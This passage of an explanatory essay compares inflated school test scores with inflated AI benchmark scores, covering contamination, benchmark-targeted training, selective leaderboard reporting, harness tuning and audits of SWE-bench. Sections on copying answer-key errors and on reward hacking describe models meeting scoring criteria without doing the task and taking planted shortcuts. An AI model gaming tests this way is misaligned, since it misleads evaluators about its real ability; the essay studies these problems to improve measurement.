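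The gap is positive in every period except the pandemic. Inflation would explain this, but pupils may really be learning more of what their state asks them to learn, because teachers follow the state's standards and a state test should match those standards better than NAEP does. Reardon and colleagues therefore use the gap only to describe how the two trends differ, not to explain why.

The timing doesn't clearly favour inflation. Theories of score inflation predict the largest gaps in a test's first years, when teachers are still learning how to prepare pupils for it. Many states introduced new tests around 2013–15, so the 2015–17 comparisons probably include many recent ones, yet the gap in that period was below average. The gap was largest in 2013–15, but that figure is based on only 26 comparisons, all in states whose tests had not changed during those two years. Testing the prediction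 properly would require grouping the results by the age of the test.

The results by subject give some support to the idea that the gap comes from differences in what the tests cover. Since 2015, the gap has been larger in reading (0.062 in grade 4 and 0.060 in grade 8) than in mathematics (0.026 and 0.041). State and NAEP trends also tend to agree less in reading. State English tests sometimes cover skills that the NAEP reading test does not, which could push the trends apart even without inflation.

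Score changes also vary more from state to state on state tests than on NAEP, and error doesn't seem to explain all of the difference. Some states may inflate their scores more than others, or pupils in some states may learn more of the material that only the state test covers.

Phelps's explanation seems less likely for this period than for the 1980s. He says that high-stakes tests now almost always come with sealed packets, outside monitors and new questions. Some teachers may still cheat, but if security is that tight, cheating is unlikely to explain most of an average gap across so many states.

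He also argues that coaching raises scores too little to matter, citing a review in which it raised scores on the SAT, a college admission test, by only 0.09 standard deviations in the verbal section and 0.16 in mathematics. Those effects are small for someone paying for a course, but they are larger than the two-year gap of 0.05 between state tests and NAEP. School test preparation differs from an SAT course, so this doesn't show that coaching caused the gap, but even weak coaching could be enough to cause it.

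For a single state, the gap is usually too uncertain to interpret. Each new version of a state test shares some questions with earlier versions, which testing companies use to put the scores on the same scale. If those questions happen to be unrepresentative, the average for the whole state shifts. Reardon and colleagues estimate that this adds an error variance of 0.003 to 0.004 to a two-year change. Together with NAEP's sampling error, this gives a typical error of about 0.07 to 0.08 in the gap for one state, grade and subject. That error is larger than the average gap, so officials can conclude almost nothing about inflation if their state's scores rise 0.05 faster than NAEP scores in one period.

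State scores can still help to predict NAEP results. Since 2015, the average two-year change has been +0.029 on state tests and −0.018 on NAEP. In the model, each extra 0.10 gained on a state test predicts only about 0.026 more on NAEP, so a state whose own scores rise by 0.13 has a predicted NAEP gain of about 0.01. The typical error of such a prediction is 0.033, smaller than the 0.047 for the NAEP result itself, which is based on a small sample. The predicted NAEP gain is much smaller than the state's own gain, but random error and differences in content account for some of the gap, so not all of it is inflation.

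### Questions that teachers can predict

Koretz and colleagues assume that citizens care about mathematics broadly, rather than as one test measures it. Phelps thinks most Americans would be happy if their third-graders had learned any one coherent curriculum. In his view, it may not matter if pupils fall behind on NAEP while mastering their own state's standards.

Scores can be inflated even by that measure, because a test covers only some of a state's standards. Tight security keeps this year's questions secret, but teachers can learn a lot from past tests if the state tests the same standards in the same way each year.

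Suppose a state's mathematics standards consist of 40 skills, and its test always covers the same 20. At first, pupils have mastered half of the tested skills and half of the untested ones, so they score 50%. Teachers then study the old papers and spend more time on the tested skills. Mastery rises to 70% for those and falls to 40% for the other 20. The test score has risen by 20 points, but mastery of all 40 skills has risen by only 5, to 55%, so 15 points of the gain are inflation. If the state instead picked 20 skills at random each year and kept its choice secret, teachers would not know which skills to neglect, and the average score would follow mastery of all 40.

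The form of a question can be just as predictable. If the test always shows fractions as slices of a circle, pupils can practise counting slices and still struggle to place a fraction on a number line. The open-ended test in the 1991 study kept the content and changed the format to detect this kind of narrow preparation.

A state can look for inflation without a separate audit test by adding questions on standards it has never tested. In the example, pupils would get 70% on the familiar questions and 40% on the new ones, for an average of 55%, which is their mastery of the whole curriculum. The same pupils answer both sets on the same day, which removes most of the problems with sampling and motivation. All the questions come from the state's own standards, so nobody can object that they cover a different curriculum.

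The new questions might be harder, so the state would first have to try both sets on pupils whose teachers had not prepared them for either. If those pupils scored 50% on each set, the 30-point difference elsewhere would probably come from what teachers had chosen to teach. The comparison works best the first time the new questions appear. Once teachers know that a standard may be tested, they have a reason to teach it, and the state needs other untested standards for its next check.

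## How AI benchmark scores rise faster than ability

AI developers can often download the whole test used to score their models, whereas a state can keep next year's mathematics questions secret. GSM8K, a common benchmark, consists of grade-school mathematics problems, and a model's score is the percentage it solves.

The agents are mainly developers, who choose a model's training data and settings and decide which version to release. Sometimes the model is the agent, because it can find ways to score well that its developer never thought of. The evaluators are the customers, investors and researchers who compare models by their scores. The bar is usually the best score a rival has published.

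*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models a benchmark score as the sum of a model's quality, a systematic bias and random noise. Developers can raise the bias in several ways, and that gain persists across retests. They can also exploit the noise by publishing the highest of several results, but that gain tends to disappear on a retest.

### Test questions in the training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, and public benchmarks are on the web too. If a developer collects pages without checking them, test questions and their answers can end up in the training data. This is called *contamination*, and it can happen by accident. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out.

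Suppose a model can answer 60% of a benchmark's questions. If a fifth of the questions leak into its training data and it gets 95% of those right, its score rises to 67%. The extra 7 points would not carry over to new questions.

Exact copies of test items are fairly easy to find by searching the training data for long runs of words that also occur in the test. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites research on cases that this search misses. A paraphrased question may share few words with the original, and a dataset derived from a benchmark can include its content without repeating any item exactly. Information can also leak when training and test examples share a source, as when one scan of a patient is in the training data and another is in the test.

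Careful developers combine several checks for overlap between training data and benchmarks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and tasks that overlapped in meaning.

Outsiders who cannot inspect the training data have to rely on indirect evidence. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) cites earlier research which found that models often do better on datasets that were already public during their training. The models may have trained on those datasets, but older datasets may also be easier.

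Contamination doesn't always raise scores much. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compared similar models trained with and without text that shared runs of words with the tests. The average score on ten benchmarks was 62.5% with the text left in and 62.3% with it removed. But the search for shared text would have missed paraphrases, and the result may not hold for a model whose training data contains many copies of a test.

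### Practising the type of question

A developer can keep every test question out of the training data and still prepare a model for the test, for instance by adding thousands of other multiple-choice questions or by rewriting web pages as questions and answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this *training on the test task*. They regard contamination as malpractice, but not training on the test task.

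They measured its effect on 56 base models, which have had general training on text but no separate tuning as chatbots. They used two of the most influential benchmarks of 2022–24, GSM8K and MMLU (a multiple-choice test of knowledge). Developers began to report practices of this kind in November 2023. After adjusting for the amount of computation used in training, the researchers found that models from after that date scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier models.

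The researchers then gave every model the same practice. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models generally improved much more than the newer ones, and the remaining difference between the groups was small and not statistically significant.

To check their explanation, the researchers also recreated the original gap by training copies of older models on practice material and comparing them with the originals. The copies' lead was slightly larger than the newer models' had been, and it disappeared once both groups had the same further practice.

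Another experiment changed only the format of the questions. Researchers normally score ARC and HellaSwag, tests of school science and common sense, by checking which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options.

| Test | Does the model see a list of options? | Lead of newer models at equal computation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | yes | about 7 points |
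| MMLU | no | small, not significant |
| ARC and HellaSwag | no | small, not significant |
| ARC and HellaSwag | yes | roughly as large as on MMLU |

Memorized answers should help in both formats, so contamination is unlikely to explain the lead. For the same amount of computation, the newer models seem to have been better at answering multiple-choice questions without knowing more.

Giving all 56 models the same practice also changed their rankings, by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU. One model moved 21 places. Measured by the best score for a given amount of computation, progress since November 2023 shrank to about a sixth of its apparent size. This comparison is designed to exclude gains from using more computation, so the newer models could still be better overall if their developers used more.

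Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found similar effects in 36 chat and instruction-tuned models and on five more benchmarks. These results come from the same team as the original finding, so they are not independent replications.

The share of the gain that is score inflation depends on the goal. If the goal is knowledge, most of the newer models' lead on MMLU was inflation, because skill at choosing among four listed options adds little knowledge. The lead on GSM8K could be partly real, because solving many mathematics problems may make a model better at mathematics. But a buyer who plans to train the model further could close much of that gap cheaply, and would be wrong to pay a lot for it.

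### Matching the training text to a benchmark

Developers train on only part of the available web text, and they often choose it by training trial models on different selections and comparing the models' benchmark scores. In the 2025 study of pretraining data, researchers targeted the benchmarks directly. They ranked web documents by their similarity to example questions from ten common "core" benchmarks and trained a model on the top tenth.

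They compared this model with two others, one trained on text matched to 39 other benchmarks and one trained on text from a standard quality filter. All three had 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and trained on the same amount of text.

| How the researchers chose the text | Average on the 10 core benchmarks | Average on the 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the core benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
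| Similar to the other benchmarks | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| Standard quality filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Compared with the standard filter, aiming the filter at the core benchmarks raised scores on them by 1.7 points and lowered scores on the others by 2.1 points. Anyone choosing by core scores alone would have picked the model that did worst on the wider set.

Aiming at a single benchmark produced a sharper trade-off. In a run with a tenth as much training, a model given text matched to HellaSwag scored 61.5 on that test but only 28.7 on MMLU, where guessing among four answers would give about 25. A model given text matched to MMLU scored 53.0 on MMLU. These results did not require leaked test questions. In the study's checks, matching text to the benchmarks' training examples worked about as well as matching it to the test questions (62.3 against 62.4).

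The core-matched model may have lost on the other 39 benchmarks partly because both better models had an advantage there. One had trained on text matched to those benchmarks. The other used the standard filter, whose designers had tested candidate filters against benchmarks, and the 39 come from their evaluation suite.

Targeting can also help when the targets are varied enough. The model matched to the 39 other benchmarks slightly outscored the standard-filter model on the core set, which it had not targeted. Five or fewer targets gave little benefit, but adding more beyond five kept raising the core scores.

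### Publishing the best of many versions

Selective reporting can raise a published score even if the developer changes nothing about the model. Suppose *n* equally good versions take a test that measures each with some random error, and the developer publishes only the highest score. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that all of them fall below *x* standard deviations is

Φ(x)ⁿ

where Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve below *x*. This gives the distribution of the winning error, and its average is how much the published score overstates the model on average.

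| Number of equally good versions | Expected overstatement, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

The first few versions help most. Going from 1 to 5 adds more than going from 5 to 50.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examines private testing on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site converts these votes into ratings. Developers could test private versions of their models there without publishing all the scores. The paper reports that in early 2025 the site hosted 27 private versions of Meta's models, shortly before the release of Llama 4, and 10 of Google's. The lead researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

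Two identical copies of a Cohere model, submitted to measure the effect of chance, got ratings of 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of about 20 points either way. Four other models ranked between them. If those are the usual 95% margins, the standard deviation of the error is about 11 points, and the highest rating among 27 identical copies would be about 22 points too high.

The researchers' own simulation gave larger gains, but their April 2025 paper reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. According to the table, the first gain would require a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27.

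*Feedback on Figure 7*, apparently written by the leaderboard's operator, objects that the simulated gain depends entirely on the spread the researchers chose. This objection seems right. The document also says that a simulation of 50 identical submissions produced negligible differences. The size of those differences depends on the number of votes, since four times as many votes would halve the standard deviation.

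The operator also replied that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. The programmer Simon Willison found this disappointing, because developers can still release whichever version scores highest. The Decoder reported that the operator disputes that submitting several versions automatically gives a developer an advantage.

How much of the winning version's lead lasts after release depends partly on whether the versions really differ. If the site keeps collecting votes, the new votes gradually remove the part of the lead that came from luck, leaving only the real difference. Suppose the true ratings of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 11 points, and voting adds random error with the same standard deviation. The winner would lead the average version by about 31 points during testing, and about half of that lead would remain.

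The surviving half reflects what the site's voters like, which isn't necessarily general ability. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger Cohere model, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. Their ratings were 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. A company that released the higher-rated version would rank higher on the leaderboard, but that version might be no better at the work its customers need.

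Testing several versions also brings in more data. The Cohere team collected 5.9% of prompts with one version on the site and 19.4% with three. In a separate experiment, the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefit on other tasks was limited.

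### The software around the model

When a model works as an agent, for example by operating a computer, it runs inside a *harness*, the software that gives it instructions, tools, and the results of its actions. Developers can tune the harness to a benchmark without changing the model.

In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, such as recovering a password. They used GPT-5.5 throughout and applied three automatic methods to improve its harness on 12 hard tasks. They then ran each harness on 10 new hard tasks without further tuning. Every agent tried each task twice. The results below for the new tasks are calculated from the published pass rates.

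| Harness | Successes on the 12 tuned tasks | Successes on the 10 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 of 24 (63%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Tuned by GEPA | 17 of 24 (71%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Tuned by Meta Harness | 16 of 24 (67%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Tuned by RELAI-VCL | 19 of 24 (79%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |

GEPA rewrites an agent's instructions after reviewing its attempts. The rewritten instructions scored higher than the originals on the tasks used for practice, but lower on new ones. Meta Harness instead changed the agent's software, for instance by making it better at detecting when a command had finished, which was useful on any task.

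The numbers are too small to rank the methods. GEPA's version gained two successes on the old tasks and lost three on the new ones, which could easily be chance. All three researchers also work for the company behind RELAI-VCL, the method with the best overall results.

The instructions are better evidence that GEPA had fitted the harness to particular tasks. GEPA expanded them from 5 lines to 103 and arranged the new text as lessons about individual tasks, without a human having to decide that it should. When the researchers later let GEPA tune on all 22 tasks, the instructions grew to 195 lines and the pass rate rose to 73%, but nobody tested that version on another new set of tasks.

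### Copying mistakes in the answer key

If a benchmark's answer key contains mistakes, a model can gain points by making the same ones. VoxPopuli is a speech-recognition benchmark made of recordings from the European Parliament, and its transcripts contain many errors. Some leave out an audible "thank you" before "Mr President", so a model that transcribes the phrase loses points.

In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues at Hume AI (2026) looked for places where a panel of four models unanimously disagreed with the transcript. They found 1,113 likely transcript errors, and human annotations supported 93% of those they could check. They then counted how often 11 open models reproduced the errors.

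About 3% of the words in the benchmark's transcripts are likely errors. The six models with the best scores reproduced 18–30% of these errors, and the other five reproduced no more than 10%. A model that reproduced 25% of them instead of 5% would lower its measured error rate by roughly 0.6 percentage points. The six leading models had error rates of 5.4–5.8%, and the rest had 6.5% or more, so copying could account for a good part of the gap between the groups.

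Many of the models could still transcribe the missing words, since they copied far fewer errors when a generic synthetic voice read the same sentences. When the voice was cloned from a speaker in the test set, the models copied errors about as often as they had originally. For five models, adding eight seconds of unrelated conversation to the end of a real VoxPopuli clip nearly stopped the copying, while adding another VoxPopuli clip did not. The sound of the benchmark's recordings seems to trigger a way of transcribing that is useful only for the benchmark.

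In another test, the researchers silenced a spoken number and checked whether the models still produced it. The leading models did so in up to about 40% of cases. But several produced the number only slightly less often on fresh recordings, so the models may have guessed some of the numbers from context.

Nobody knows how the copying developed. In a widely used version of VoxPopuli, 40% of the speakers in the test set also appear in the training set, but the leading models copied errors for those speakers no more often than for the others (22% against 26%). Lebryk and colleagues list memorization, leaked data and choosing models by their benchmark scores among the possible causes. A developer could therefore unknowingly release a model that copies the answer key.

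### Exploiting the scorer

A model can also get points by meeting the scoring criteria without doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. For example, a model asked to write a program that passes certain checks might write one that works only for those checks. Training that rewards passing checks can accidentally encourage this, because it rewards both this kind of program and one that works in general.

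*BAITBENCH* isolates shortcut-taking by planting optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Each task also has an honest route, so the lack of one cannot explain why an agent takes a shortcut.

An evaluator who detects cheating still has to decide how to score it. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, completes 50 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30.

| Treatment of the 20 cases of cheating | Success rate |
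|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 70% |
| Leave them out | 62.5% |
| Count them as failures | 50% |

Counting tasks on which an agent cheated as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Counting them as failures may be too harsh, since the agent might have completed some of them honestly. Leaving them out gives an accurate score only if the agent would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if agents cheat mainly when a task is too hard for them.

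Whether evaluators count cheating as success can matter even more when they convert success rates into the length of task that an agent completes half the time. Suppose an agent completes half of all eight-hour tasks without cheating, and its success rate falls by 5 percentage points whenever the length doubles. If cheating adds 10 points at every length, counting it as success raises the measured length by two doublings, from 8 hours to 32.

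### Inflation without intent

Developers can inflate benchmark scores in several ways without meaning to mislead anyone. They usually know when they add practice questions, target a benchmark or test 27 versions of a model, but they may do so to build a better product. Contamination, fitting a harness to particular tasks, copying an answer key and reward hacking can all happen without their knowledge.

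Ordinary development can have a similar effect. For example, the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 used extensive benchmark tests to help choose their mix of training data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider this a subtle way of training on the test task.

Small choices of this kind can add up. Suppose a developer repeatedly chooses between two options that are equally good for a model's general ability, but that each shift its score on one benchmark by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Choosing the higher-scoring option gains about 0.17 points on average, so 30 choices would raise the score by about 5 points. Unlike the lucky score of the best of 27 identical models, this gain would persist on a retest, because the chosen options do improve performance on that benchmark. It would disappear on a test whose results were unrelated to those shifts.

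## How much of the measured AI progress was real

Developers can raise a benchmark score without making a model more capable. To estimate how much of the recent progress in scores came about this way, researchers need a second measure, as they do with school tests.

Checking whether a benchmark gain is real requires testing both old and new models on similar work that nobody prepared them for. Suppose an old model scores 40% on the benchmark and 20% on the unprepared work, while a new model scores 70% and 50%. The benchmark overstates both models by 20 points, but the 30-point gain is real. If the new model scored only 30% on the unprepared work, 20 of the 30 points would be score inflation. A benchmark can therefore overstate what models can do and still measure their progress correctly, as long as the overstatement stays the same size.

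### New questions and leaked ones

The most direct check is to write new questions of the same kind and test the same models on both the old and new questions. The new questions may be harder, so researchers also need to test a model that could not have prepared for the original benchmark, such as one trained before it came out. If that model scores 2 points lower on the new questions and a recent model scores 10 points lower, about 8 points of the recent model's original score probably came from preparation.

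Researchers can also find leaked questions and remove them from the score. Across 20 benchmarks, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some base models could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving those items no credit lowered some models' scores substantially and changed the ranking. Other developers and researchers who build on public base models may inherit the leaked questions without knowing it.

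Giving no credit for leaked questions is a harsh correction, because a model might have answered some of them without help. In the earlier example, leaking a fifth of the questions raised a model's score from 60% to 67%. Giving no credit for that fifth lowers the score to 48%. Scoring only the remaining questions gives 60%, which is correct if the leaked questions were no easier or harder than the rest.

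### Benchmarks that developers report and those they don't

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) examines many benchmarks at once for signs of inflation. Most of the team works at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The others work at Google DeepMind, which funded the study and also develops AI models.

The researchers could estimate a model's ability on a single scale from whichever benchmarks it had been tested on. They counted a benchmark as "optimized for" if any of eight large developers had published a score on it for one of its own models. To keep the two groups of benchmarks similar in difficulty, they used only those from 2024 or later. That left nine in the "optimized for" group, including the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and they chose ten for the other group.

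They then estimated each model's ability twice, once from each group. If developers inflate the scores they publish, the estimates from the first group should be higher. The two estimates need a common reference point, so one benchmark has to appear in both groups. The researchers repeated the comparison with different shared benchmarks and averaged the results.

Models' measured ability was 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that developers report. The leading models had been improving by about 0.55 units a year, so the difference equals two to three months of progress.

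To test whether chance could explain the difference, the researchers randomly split the benchmarks into two groups, 100 times for each reference benchmark. On average, about 22% of the random splits produced a difference at least as large as the observed one, with a range of 10% to 37% across reference benchmarks. Even the lowest figure is twice the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

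With so few benchmarks, though, the test could easily have missed inflation as large as four months of progress. If differences between random groups follow a bell curve, a p-value of 0.22 implies that their standard deviation is about 0.10 to 0.16 units, depending on whether the test counts differences in one direction or both. The true difference would then have to be about 0.27 to 0.39 units, or roughly six to eight months of progress, for the test to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

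This test would miss some kinds of inflation even with more data. If every model gained equally on a benchmark, the method would treat the benchmark as easier and leave its estimates of the models' abilities unchanged. The unreported benchmarks may also have inflated scores if they share a question format with the reported ones.

A significant difference would also have been hard to interpret. Developers may report a benchmark because it covers work that customers want, and then really improve at that work. Ho and colleagues found signs of such specialization. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

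So the result is good evidence against the idea that most recent progress exists only on the benchmarks developers advertise, but it doesn't rule out inflation equivalent to several months of progress.

### The SWE-bench Verified audit

SWE-bench is built from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts with a report of a bug or missing feature that the project has since dealt with. A model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, and writes its own change, called a *patch*. Hidden tests check whether the patch solves the problem without breaking anything else. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

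The best score on SWE-bench Verified later rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, more slowly than before. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI asked whether the models or the remaining tasks were at fault. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks were flawed.

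In about a third of the audited tasks, the tests were too strict. One task is to change a tool that draws diagrams of code, and its tests require a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In almost a fifth of the tasks, the tests covered more than the description did. In one, the original patch had fixed three problems with a mathematical function, and the tests check all three, but the description mentions only one.

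Such flaws lower the scores of models that solve the task as described and favor models that have memorized the original patch, which contains the missing detail. Suppose 84 of every 100 tasks are sound, and the other 16 each depend on a detail that nobody could work out from the description.

| Model | Sound tasks solved | Missing details remembered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | none | 76% |
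| B | 90% | half | 84% |
| C | 95% | none | 80% |

All three models score below their success rates on sound tasks. C is the best programmer, but B gets the highest score, 8 points more than A, even though A and B are equally good programmers. Memory also matters more as models improve, because a model that already solves nearly every sound task can gain many more points only on the broken ones.

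OpenAI's own model seems to have benefited. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its benchmark score. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning included the detail, drawn from memory, that the Django project had added it around version 4.1. Some of the other 30 solutions may have been lucky guesses, or the tasks may have been easier than the reviewers thought.

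The company also had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to find out what they had memorized. GPT-5 had the original patch and up to 15 turns with each model, and another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original patch or specific wording from the description. In one case, Google's model did so when given only the task's identification number.

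OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflect meaningful improvement in real software development. There is strong evidence that the models had already seen some of the tasks, and that this helped them because the tests were flawed. But the evidence doesn't show how many points each model gained from memory, and OpenAI's audit left out the easier tasks, which account for most of the points. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to abandon the benchmark, since Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history.

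Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5–10% of SWE-bench Verified tasks were flawed. It still offers results for the benchmark but now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### From 23% to 80% on SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported an audit of this benchmark too. AI agents supervised by humans judged 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken, while software engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

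Broken tasks cannot explain the whole rise. In the worst case, the first models failed every broken task and the latest passed every one. The broken tasks, 30% of the benchmark, would then account for 30 of the 57 points gained, and the sound tasks for the other 27. Since sound tasks make up 70% of the benchmark, the pass rate on them would have risen by about 39 percentage points in eight months.

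That is still a lot, although it may not all be general ability. Developers may have trained models on similar tasks or improved the harness, and models can memorize sound tasks as well as broken ones.

The latest score, 80.3%, is also suspiciously high, because a model that solved every sound task and no others would score about 70%. At least 10 of the points therefore came from tasks that OpenAI considers broken. Some of these tasks have tests that check so little that an incomplete patch can pass. The engineers named this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark.

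By the engineers' count, 34.1% of tasks are broken, so at least 14 points came from broken tasks. Incomplete tests can account for at most 9.4 of those points. That leaves about 5 from tasks that should have been very hard to pass, such as those with overly strict tests or misleading descriptions. The models may have remembered or guessed details, or the engineers may have labeled tasks as broken when a good programmer could solve them. OpenAI's earlier audit found that models remembered much less of SWE-bench Pro than of SWE-bench Verified, and that none could reproduce a complete original patch word for word.

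### Would the projects accept the patches?

A patch can pass every test and still be unusable, for example because it is hard to read or breaks something the tests don't cover. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, asked four programmers who maintain three of the SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches written by five models (METR, 2026). The models ranged from an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

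Reviewers can be inconsistent or unusually strict, so METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had accepted. The reviewers accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model whose patches were acceptable on 34% of tasks got an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 points higher on the benchmark's own tests than with the reviewers. The standard error was 2.7 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. METR concludes that reviewers would not have accepted roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke other code or failed to fix the reported problem.

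This gap is in the level of the scores, and it would overstate progress only if it grew over time. The evidence that it grew is weak. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than reviewers' scores, with a standard error of 5.5, so the true difference could be anywhere from about −1 to 20 points a year. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the reviewers' scores rose faster than the test scores.

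The reviews also contain evidence of real improvement. The share of tasks on which a model both passed the tests and satisfied the reviewers rose sharply from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the improvement was mostly in code quality, which the benchmark's tests don't measure, so the benchmark probably understated how much more useful the models had become.

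METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The reviewers also lacked the automatic checks they normally use, and they knew the patches had passed tests. The results for these five models may not hold for newer ones.

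METR had found a similar problem in a smaller study, *Research Update* (2025), which looked at 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The changes were much larger, averaging more than 500 lines of code instead of about 17. Agents often wrote working code that nobody could use as it was, because it lacked adequate tests or had poor formatting or quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, plus or minus 19 points. In the later study, METR told reviewers to ignore missing tests, so that study's acceptance rates may be somewhat too high.

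### Whether SWE-bench training helps with other coding

Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, checked whether models trained for SWE-bench also get better at other programming. Most of the team works at JetBrains, which makes programming tools. They compared seven public models with the models they were based on. Other researchers had trained the seven on records of agents solving tasks like those in SWE-bench.

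The researchers chose tasks that should have made any improvement easy to see. Django supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so they created three new kinds of task from Django's code: writing a missing function, completing a half-written one, and finding and fixing a broken one. They also used recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming puzzles.

The developers of the seven models reported gains of 13 to 33 points on SWE-bench. On the other tasks, scores fell in 18 of the 28 comparisons and rose in 10.

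Two of the models are responsible for much of the decline, because they sometimes ignored the required answer format. Without them, 11 comparisons show a decline and 9 an improvement. These are the average changes for the other five, calculated from the published scores:

| Task | Average change, in points |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | +25.6 |
| Writing a missing Django function | +2.6 |
| Completing a Django function | −3.7 |
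| Repairing a Django function | −3.6 |
| LiveCodeBench puzzles | −0.2 |

Almost none of the 25.6-point gain carried over to the other kinds of programming, so little of it counts as progress if the goal is to be good at all of them. All five models improved slightly at writing missing functions, but most got worse at completing and repairing functions. The researchers ran each test only once, so the small changes may be noise.

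The researchers also trained models on each of the three Django tasks. All six models improved on the task they had practised, but performance declined in 13 of the 18 comparisons on tasks they had not practised.

The SWE-bench gain may reflect a useful skill. On SWE-bench, a model works through many steps, searching a project and running commands, while in the Django tests it had to answer without such tools. Training could have taught the models to work in steps, which would help a programmer who wants an agent but would not show up in the other tests. The result still counts against the claim that a higher SWE-bench score means better coding in general.

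It is also weak evidence about the leading models. The seven models were small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and their developers had trained them for one kind of task, while large developers train on a much wider range of material. Shibaev and colleagues accept that the leading models have clearly become better at coding, and that benchmarks can separate models that are far apart in ability, but they consider benchmarks unreliable for choosing between models with similar scores.

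### Faster coding and finished software

Someone who pays for AI tools may care less about patches than about how much finished software they get. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. At the time, the best models could complete 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own. METR thinks the slowdown is slightly less surprising given the gap between passing the benchmark's tests and satisfying human reviewers.

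A disappointing effect on output doesn't prove that benchmark scores were inflated, because writing code is only part of producing software. Suppose a team spends 100 hours on each release, 30 of them writing code and 70 deciding what to build, reviewing it and testing it. If AI really makes writing code three times as fast, a release takes 80 hours, and the team can produce only 25% more releases.

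Output may not rise at all if writing code faster creates more work elsewhere. In this example, twenty extra hours of reviewing would cancel out the whole gain. The team might need those hours because the AI's code is poor, which would be a good reason to doubt its benchmark score, or because the team now attempts more ambitious changes.

Counts of activity can instead overstate the benefit. The same team might make three times as many changes to its code per hour of writing, though the real benefit would be much smaller. If a manager rewarded programmers for that number, they could raise it further by splitting their work into smaller changes.

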